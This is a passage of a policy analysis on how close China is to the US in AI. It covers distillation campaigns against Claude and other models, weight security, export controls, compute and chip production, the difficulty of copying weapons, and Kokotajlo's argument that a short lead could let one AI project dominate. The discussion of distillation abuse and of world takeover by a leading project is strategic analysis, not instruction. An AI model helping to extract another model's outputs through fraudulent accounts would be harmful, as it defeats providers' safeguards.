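Distillation transfers a model's skills by training another model on its answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the practice becomes contentious when they use a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

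The number of exchanges differed greatly between the companies. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per exchange to estimate how much training data Moonshot and MiniMax obtained. The table applies his assumption to all three companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens | Skills sought |
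|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | coding, tool use |

For comparison, Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples to train its open model Olmo 3. DeepSeek's total was a small fraction of that, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. Moonshot and MiniMax had enough to improve their models meaningfully. Anthropic may have missed some of the traffic, and the companies may also have used other American models.

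Distillation can begin as soon as a model is released. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still monitoring MiniMax's distillation campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. Collecting answers takes less time than the steps that follow, in which the developer has to filter the data, train on it and fix whatever the new examples have made worse.

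Anthropic says it traced the accounts to the three companies with high confidence, using technical records and, in Moonshot's case, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes Chinese companies look more innovative than they are, which would mean that the controls work better than they seem to. Its evidence that the campaigns happened is much stronger than its evidence of how much they helped the companies.

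Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also complained of similar activity in February, with Google citing an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April accused mainly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

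The companies left most of the reply to Beijing. Moonshot declined to comment on the agencies' accusations, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right that American companies also use distillation, but this does not address the charge that the Chinese companies used false accounts to get round a ban.

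### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The three agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens the time they need to develop a model, but give no estimate in months. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that China can "never get ahead" because it copies American models. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that distillation is part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

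Lambert and Beren think distillation helps, but that most people exaggerate how much. They argue that its value depends on the stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then show it worked examples to imitate, and then improve it by reinforcement learning. A rival model's answers are most useful as worked examples. Reinforcement learning depends on the model's own attempts, so the developer needs compute to generate them and can't substitute another model's answers. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, distillation contributes less to the final result.

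Beren adds that Chinese companies could pay experts in China to write worked examples, as American companies do in the United States, but choose to distil because it is much cheaper. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says the main exception is a skill that the follower's model does not yet have, such as solving the advanced physics problems on which American models are far ahead. For such skills, a first set of good answers can save a lot of work. A ban on distillation would therefore probably delay China more in new skills than in established ones.

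Both writers have a stake in distillation. Beren's employer, the AI company Zyphra, distils models itself, and Lambert builds open models with data generated by other models. But outsiders can check the mechanism they explain against published research, whereas the agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

Some dates in the agencies' advisory also conflict. It says DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but its list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so that version could have drawn on older models in the list, such as GPT-4o, but not on these two. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

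The evidence about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is similarly mixed. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, which Lambert thinks left too little time for Fable 5 to have mattered. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers that month saw no evidence for the claim and pointed to the model's technical innovations.

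OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, the campaign to extract hidden reasoning began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July with up to 16,000 requests, and OpenAI had stopped it by 28 July. The peak came more than a week after Kimi K3's release, so most of this activity could have helped only later models.

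Stronger evidence comes from the model itself. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a study that found particular passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning up to a million times easier to draw out of Kimi K3 than out of the next model in the ranking. Kimi K3 probably trained on such text. Moonshot may not have collected all of it directly, since Beren notes that reasoning by American models is now all over the internet. The study also doesn't show how much worse Kimi K3 would have been without this text.

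Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that Chinese companies would suffer a temporary setback if American companies managed to end distillation, and that it would be worst for independent companies and milder for large ones such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. The estimates in section four are based mostly on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are independent, so the measured gap could widen noticeably until these companies adapted or a larger one overtook them.

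Ending distillation would be difficult while American companies sell access to their models. The agencies advise them to check customers' identities, give suspected copiers less useful answers, or quietly send them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A company that wrongly suspected an honest customer would be secretly selling them a worse product. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop completely, because the only sure method is for a company to offer its best models only inside its own products.

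Distillation can pass on only the information and abilities that appear in the American model's outputs, a limit that matters for nuclear deterrence. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) mentions an earlier Reuters report that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of American models. This could give the Chinese military better general assistants, but not the American navy's recordings of submarines or any military model that the United States kept secret.

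### Stolen weights

Stealing the weights would give the thief the whole model at once, including abilities its owner had never released. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of protection by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
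| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

The leading companies' own statements are consistent with section one's estimate of level two or three. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 that it was at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, but its policy did not aim to stop state programmes that targeted the company specifically. Companies have tightened security since 2024, but neither company comes close to claiming level five in these statements.

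Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that even a private company's crash programme would probably fail to protect model weights if stealing them were China's top priority. In the expert's view, only something like a government project could cut the risk of theft below 10 per cent, and it would take years to prepare. Washington has been more hesitant. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from Horizon Launchpad, describes an executive order on AI security that settled on a voluntary approach.

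There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights by a foreign state. The known leaks were smaller. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers, and in 2024 someone at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. The American accusations of 2026 concern distillation, and OpenAI said that Moonshot had not broken into its systems. This is weak reassurance, because a good intelligence service would try to leave no trace, and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet.

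Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China greatly without the recipe for building its successor. He worried most about the theft of a model able to automate AI research, just as such models were about to speed up progress. He thought China could then use the stolen model to develop a better one, and the American lead would vanish even if China had been far behind the day before.

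Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a theft of model weights in *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company in their story is about six months behind an American one. Chinese leaders must choose between stealing the American company's current model and waiting for a better one, by which time security may have improved. In February 2027 they steal a newer model, which has roughly tripled the pace at which the American company improves its algorithms. Later that year China is only about two months behind.

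If China normally reaches each American level of capability after eight months, stealing a model one month after its developer finishes training it would cut the lead for that model from eight months to one, plus the time needed to get it running. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the American advantage on the day of the theft would fall from four times the task length to about 1.2 times. Whether it stays there depends on how fast each side then improves, which depends in turn on the compute each has to run and develop the model.

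China would not have to steal a rival's model weights immediately to protect its nuclear deterrent. If the rival needs 24 months to build a disarming capability and countermeasures take 12, China has to start on countermeasures within 12 months. A theft at any time in that first year would be soon enough, even if China had no other way to catch up. A faster build-out would leave less time for a theft to help.

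### What happens if the leaders close the channels

Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security would slow American research. He argues that a country is better off making progress at, say, 90 per cent of full speed and keeping the results than letting its rival take everything. Whether the lead grows depends on how much the follower slows down as well.

In the table, China begins eight months behind and security cuts American progress to 90 per cent of its present speed. The table shows how long catching up with the United States would take, depending on how fast China progresses without the channels. All the speeds are invented, and each country's speed stays constant.

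| Chinese speed without the channels | Time to reach the American level now | The same, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 8 months | 5.6 months |
| 85 per cent | 9.4 months | 10.8 months |
| 70 per cent | 11.4 months | 18.3 months |
| 50 per cent | 16 months | 35.2 months |

If China did not need the channels, American secrecy would only help it catch up. If losing them slowed China to 70 per cent of its present speed, it would be more than 12 months behind in about two months, which is enough to open a window against a two-year build-out if countermeasures take a year. At 85 per cent, falling that far behind would take almost four years. These figures use the forward-looking gap, which widens as soon as China slows. The backward-looking gap would still be about eight months on the first day.

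Beren's and Interconnected's arguments suggest that ending distillation alone would leave China close to the top in AI. Closing every channel at once could have a much larger effect, because one channel can make up for the loss of another. Suppose Chinese companies could match an American advance in six months by distillation, in eight by following leaked or published ideas, and in 18 by working it out alone. Ending distillation would delay them by only two months, but cutting off those ideas too would delay them by another ten. So the small effect that experts expect from closing one channel is a poor guide to the effect of complete secrecy, which would also be far harder to achieve, since a company that sells a model to millions of people cannot hide what the model can do.

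American policy is moving towards secrecy, though mostly to prevent distillation. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington is using the issue to align Congress, the administration and industry, and American companies have begun a rare collaboration against distillation. Lawfare doubts that the White House's plan will frighten Chinese companies. Anthropic limited what outsiders could copy more than any of these measures did by offering Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but Chinese developers still learned from the announcement that such a model was possible.

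Some Chinese companies are becoming more closed too. Alibaba has kept its largest Qwen models, such as Qwen3-Max, closed while publishing smaller ones, and Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. This would slow other Chinese companies, which learn from the leader's papers and weights, and leave China more dependent on one or two developers. It would not immediately increase the American lead over the best Chinese developer, because a company does not slow its own work by ceasing to publish.

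Closed Chinese models would also make the gap harder to measure. American agencies could still test models that were on sale, but they would know less about how Chinese companies had built them and nothing about models kept for internal or military use. An American government might then think it was a year ahead when it was only a few months ahead, and rely on that lead in a crisis.

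## What copying a model does not transfer: compute, industry and fielded weapons

A country that copies a rival's best model still needs chips to run it, factories to make what it designs, and engineers who can get complicated weapons to work. This is why Delaney adds a caveat, in section one, about China's shortage of chips. If he is right, a gap of a few months between models understates the difference in how the two countries could use them.

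### Ten times the copies

Suppose two states run the same model, and each chip runs one copy that works as fast as a human engineer. If the leader sets aside a million chips for weapons research and the follower 100,000, the leader has the equivalent of ten times as many engineers. These figures are invented, and only their ratio matters.

Ten times as many copies would do ten times the research only if they could split it into independent pieces and never duplicated each other's work. Copies of one model have the same training, so many of them will have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Economists often allow for duplication by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. If the power is 0.7, ten times as many copies do about five times as much research, and if it is 0.5, they do about three times as much. Nobody knows the right power for copies of an AI model.

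Physical work also limits how much extra copies can speed up a project. An AI system can design an interceptor quickly, but a factory has to build the prototype and a crew has to fire it, and these steps take as long with a million copies as with 100,000. The leader could use its extra chips to run each copy faster, which would shorten the design work but not the test. The table shows how many months the leader would need for a project that takes the follower 36, if physical work takes both sides equally long.

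| Share of the follower's 36 months that is physical work | Ten times the copies do ten times the work | They do five times the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| A quarter | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| Half | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| Three quarters | 27.9 | 28.8 |

If half the project is physical work, the leader finishes 14 to 16 months before the follower, even though their models are identical. That lead is longer than the gap between models, which most estimates in section four put at five to eight months. So the objection is serious, even after allowing for duplication and waiting. It is even more serious for research into AI itself, where many of the experiments run on chips and extra chips shorten the waiting too.

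A follower can catch up in chips over time, as it can in models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both countries' stocks grew at that pace, a follower with a tenth of the chips would reach the leader's present number in two and a half years. Algorithmic efficiency also grows about threefold a year, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute, in line with Aschenbrenner's estimate in section five. If those savings apply to running models as well as training them, the follower could match the leader's present number of copies in about 14 months, or about 18 months if its chips grew only 1.5-fold a year. A follower that stole the weights on the first day would still face this delay.

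### How much compute each country has

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same processing power on paper. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Other estimates differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign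 data centres, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide.

With the American share at 72 per cent, these central estimates give the United States roughly 5 to 14 times as much compute as China, so the tenfold gap in the example is realistic. Comparing data centres by electrical capacity can understate the gap, because many have few AI chips or none. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts the United States at 53.7 gigawatts and China at 31.9, a ratio of only 1.7, but cites an estimate that as many as 80 per cent of China's data centres may be idle because the country cannot make enough advanced servers to fill them.

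The largest sites differ in the same way. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch estimates that this is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. It expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

National totals matter less if a government can concentrate its chips on a single problem. If the United States has 72 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents, one per cent of its stock is 144,000. China could match that with about 5 per cent of ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million. American chips mostly belong to private companies that rent them to customers, while China's government could probably direct its companies to help protect its nuclear forces. The compute gap would therefore hurt China less in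 a few urgent projects than in a broad contest across the whole economy and every kind of weapon.

### Export controls since December 2025

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip with the H100's processing power and more memory, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that under a January 2026 rule, officials would review each application separately instead of presuming refusal, and exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers.

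The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

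Much of the obstruction came from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that American regulators required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs* repeats a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. If allowed in, they would add about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026.

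The figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which is $4,000 a chip if those sales covered all of them. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered a weaker Nvidia card at a list price of more than $11,000. Either many of the chips reached Hong Kong by another route or there are far fewer of them. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but did not explain why.

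Two days later Washington tightened its rules on rented compute. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on to China. It applies worldwide and can cover chips already installed in foreign data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is low, about 750 H100s or H200s, and operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

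ChinaTalk's estimate lists foreign cloud services among China's main sources of compute, which suggests that this rule could hurt China, though no one has yet measured its effect. The Modern War Institute essay calls export controls "porous and politically ephemeral", and the smuggling estimates and the reversals of 2025 and 2026 support that. The essay also says that permission to sell H200s significantly eroded the American advantage in compute, but this is an overstatement because so few of the chips got through.

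### Chinese chips

If China cannot import enough chips, it has to make them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so the gap in compute is much wider. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Google's AI chips add to the American total, and the company that supplies them shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

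Huawei's most powerful chip does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, but the immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch estimates that some 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use foreign memory stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, exhausting that supply. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

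Chinese memory makers are expanding, so after 2028 China's weaker chips become a larger problem than its memory supply. American controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, and JPMorganChase's analysts think a Chinese rival to the Dutch company that makes them is at least a decade away. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

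The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, claiming that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, which imply that a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to nearly four times Nvidia's 2026 production. The Council's claim looks exaggerated, but the gap is still large. If Epoch is right, China's stock of compute, now perhaps a seventh of America's, will fall further behind as older chips wear out and newer ones make up more of each country's total. China's chip shortage could then matter more to deterrence in 2028 than it does now, even if its models stay as close to America's as they are today.

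### Electricity and factories

The comparison looks very different for heavy industry. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI industry into eight layers and assesses whether China or a "G7+" group of the United States and its partners leads in each. It rates the two sides as equal in models, which puts China higher than most of the estimates in section four do. The right-hand column adds what each layer could contribute to a disarming capability or to defeating one.

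| Layer | Who leads | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China, dominant | Motors, sensors and electronics |
| Energy | China | Running data centres and factories |
| Semiconductors | G7+, dominant | Copies of AI models |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+, dominant | Copies of AI models |
| AI models | Parity | Design and analysis |
| Connectivity infrastructure | G7+, slight edge | Links between sensors and weapons |
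| Connected devices | China, dominant | Cheap drones and decoys |
| Digital applications and services | G7+, dominant | Little direct use |

A shortage of chips limits how much China gains from its electricity supply. The Modern War Institute essay reports that China has more than twice America's generating capacity and is adding to it 15 times as fast. Cheap power lets Huawei connect hundreds of its chips into systems with specifications close to those of the best American ones, though they use more electricity to do the same work. Electricity would become a large advantage if China solved its memory problem while American companies were still waiting for grid connections.

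Factories matter more directly. Pimpale's plan for a disarming capability needs around 100,000 orbital interceptors, whereas the cheapest countermeasures are decoy launchers, mesh and covered roads. China's strengths in devices, batteries and electrical equipment help it most as a defender, because they suit it to making large numbers of simple things quickly. The United States has the advantage in space weapons because it launches far more satellites than any other country. China's spare factories would not help it intercept missiles from orbit until it could launch as many.

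More factories can also make up for fewer copies of a model. Suppose the leader uses its extra copies for research and designs a weapon in 12 months, but its factories then need 24 months to make enough of them. The follower takes 24 months to design the weapon but, with twice the factory capacity, 12 months to produce it. Both finish in month 36. The leader's advantage is largest for weapons that are hard to design and easy to make, such as malware, and smallest for weapons that an army needs by the thousand.

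Each side also depends on inputs that the other could cut off. JPMorganChase notes that China restricted exports of critical minerals in 2025, and that Washington has been reluctant to retaliate while it relies on them. If an American build-out needed Chinese minerals, Beijing could delay it and would have warning that it had begun. American chips depend on Taiwanese factories, which a war over Taiwan might close. But Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so a war would not obviously narrow the gap in compute.

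### Copying a weapon is harder than copying a model

A thief with enough chips can use stolen model weights as well as their owner can, but stolen weapon designs are less useful to the thief than to the owner. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make the best-known argument that weapons are hard to copy in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Many scholars had assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader paid to discover, and that globalisation and hacking have made copying easier still. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that the added difficulty of copying them now outweighs these advantages.

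A modern fighter jet has a great many parts, and changing one can worsen the performance of others. To build it, a country needs specialised suppliers, test facilities and engineers who have learned from earlier mistakes. Much of what those engineers know was never written down, so hackers cannot steal it. A country that acquires the blueprints may still need years to learn why the original designers made each choice.

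Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up with a rival's new weapon. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in December 1906. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship less than three years later, in October 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service 12 years later, in 2017, although Chinese hackers had stolen data on American stealth aircraft. Early J-20s flew with Russian engines because China could not yet make good enough ones.

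Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and China had less experience with advanced aircraft in 2005 than it has now. It has since built the J-20 in large numbers and replaced the plane's Russian engines with its own. AI could also weaken the argument if good models gave both sides some of the expertise they lack. Models will help most where engineers have written down what they know, and least in the kind of manufacturing that worries Pimpale. A country can still be eight months behind in AI and twelve years behind in a weapon, so equal models do not imply equal arms.

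The near-parity argument does not depend on equal arms, though. A threatened state needs enough of its missiles to survive, and it can protect them without copying the system that threatens them. China could hide a launcher under mesh without its own fleet of orbital interceptors. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies when the only good countermeasure is itself a complex weapon, most clearly a quieter submarine. The United States has been improving its nuclear submarines for 70 years, and China could not get that experience from a model, stolen or not.

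### The leader is slow too

The complexity that slows the follower also slows the leader, because the first country to build a weapon has to find and fix every fault itself. The US Air Force set out its need for what became the F-22 in 1981, the prototype flew in 1990, and the aircraft entered service in 2005. AI might shorten such a programme a great deal, but the F-22's delays came from money and politics as well as engineering, and AI does less to shorten delays caused by money and politics.

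Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes a broader case that new technology changes the balance of power slowly. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he argues that countries became powerful more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as machine tools, through many industries than by inventing it first. Britain developed a cheap way to make wrought iron in the late 1700s, but the method had its main effect on growth only after about 1815, once other industries had learned to build iron machinery. Germany, France and Britain later led in science, but the United States gained most from machine tools because it trained more mechanical engineers and connected them to industry. If AI follows the same pattern, Ding said, its effect on national productivity might not appear for four decades.

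Four decades is a poor estimate of how long a disarming capability would take to develop. Ding is writing about productivity across whole economies, and a government can advance one military project much faster than a technology spreads on its own. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about three years. Ding's argument is a stronger objection to Aschenbrenner's idea that superintelligence would quickly transform the leader's entire industrial base. It also suggests that China has one advantage, since Chinese policy puts more weight on spreading cheap, adequate models through the economy, while American companies concentrate on the best ones.

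Armed forces also take years to absorb AI, according to The Cipher Brief, which calls a lead of three to six months in models effectively meaningless militarily. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the magazine that most military AI programmes stall between the prototype and a system that commanders trust, because they need clean data, clear lines of authority and connections to old equipment. The Pentagon has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release, but installing a model is only the first step towards such a system.

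Whether these delays help the near-parity argument depends on whether they slow the leader's build-out more than the rival's countermeasures. Under the condition in section three, if the build-out takes 24 months and countermeasures take 12, the leader needs a lead of more than 12 months. The table shows how the required lead changes if complexity makes one or both take 50% longer.

| What takes half as long again | Build-out | Countermeasures | Lead needed |
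|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Both | 36 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Only the build-out | 36 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Only the countermeasures | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months |

China's land-based missiles fit the third row best, because sensors and interceptors are complex and the first countermeasures are simple. The difficulty of building weapons strengthens the near-parity argument here, since a disarming strike would need a 24-month lead in AI, far more than eight months. China's submarines are closer to the fourth row, where an eight-month lead would be enough. They now carry only about an eighth of its warheads, so China can tolerate weak submarines while its mobile launchers and silos remain safe. An attacker who could stop land-based missiles in flight would leave China much more dependent on its submarines, the part of its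 deterrent that would be hardest to improve quickly.

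## Whether a gap of months can become worth years

The near-parity argument assumes that an eight-month lead is short. The most serious objection is that once AI does most AI research, the leader could make years of progress, by today's standards, before the follower caught up. Aschenbrenner's remark that a lead of months might be enough depends on this idea.

Suppose AI improves s times as fast as it does now. If the follower still reaches each level eight months after the leader, the leader's advantage equals 8s months of progress at today's rate. At s = 10, that is 80 months, or more than six and a half years. The table shows the same calculation for the five- to eight-month range that most estimates in section four support.

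| Speed of AI progress | Five-month lead is worth | Eight-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 5 months | 8 months |
| Twice as fast | 10 months | 16 months |
| Three times | 15 months | 2 years |
| Five times | 25 months | 3.3 years |
| Ten times | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |

The leader gains this advantage while the follower is still moving at the old speed. Suppose the follower is eight months behind, and AI starts to improve ten times as fast once it reaches a certain level. For the eight months after the leader reaches that level, it progresses ten times as fast as the follower. The follower then reaches the same level and speeds up too, so it stays eight months behind.

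Even a tenfold speed-up would give the leader a smaller lead than some historical comparisons assume. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War assumes a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. For an eight-month lead to be worth that much, progress would have to be 30 to 45 times as fast as it is now, in weapons as well as in AI.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the fullest case that short leads could be decisive. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he accepted the forecast of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more. Many people had argued, often citing Christiano, that nobody would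 get far enough ahead to dominate if AI progress was continuous and spread among many developers.

Kokotajlo concluded from military history that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. New types of warship repeatedly made older fleets worthless, and a modern fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He also imagined rating countries like chess players, where a 400-point lead means winning about 90 per cent of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks from 30 years to between three years and about four months.

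Kokotajlo then explained how one project could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Suppose, for illustration, that the world publishes 100 useful ideas a month, the leading project finds another 12 that it keeps secret, and its closest rival finds 10. After ten months the leader can use 1,120 ideas and the rival 1,100. The leader has produced only a small part of the world's progress, yet it is ahead of everyone and its lead grows every month. He added that a project with more ideas would also find new ones faster, which would widen the gap further.

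To widen its lead, the leader still has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments while research sped up 10- to 100-fold. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries, since investors or a government could support it for about five years. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does.

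In his scenario the leading companies stop publishing, and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months as AI progress accelerates. He wrote that those six months would be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-age progress, but the 10- to 100-fold speed-up he assumed would make them worth 5 to 50 years. The lead therefore passes his 30-year test only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial age.

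His historical examples are also a poor guide to nuclear deterrence, because none of the countries and colonies that lost to better-equipped powers could destroy the attacker's cities in return. A small nuclear arsenal can make up for decades of technological backwardness. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, 58 years after the United States put its first one into service. By Kokotajlo's rule the United States should easily defeat an opponent that far behind, and in a conventional war it probably could. But a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles would cost about $3.5 trillion, according to the estimate in section two.

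### The mistake he found

A few months later Kokotajlo realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example above, the leader is 20 ideas ahead after ten months, but its rival gains 110 ideas a month, so the rival is less than six days behind. If everyone started finding ideas ten times as fast, the same 20 ideas would put the leader only 13 hours ahead. It would need ten times as many secret ideas to keep its original lead in time.

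He explained the difference with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart, as happens when every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If 90 per cent of each car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both, as published progress helps leader and follower alike, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

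Kokotajlo withdrew only part of his argument. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during such a period, and that leads of this length are fairly common. He gave up the claim that a leader would have a good chance of keeping such a lead while progress sped up around it. He wrote that if most progress came from outside, keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

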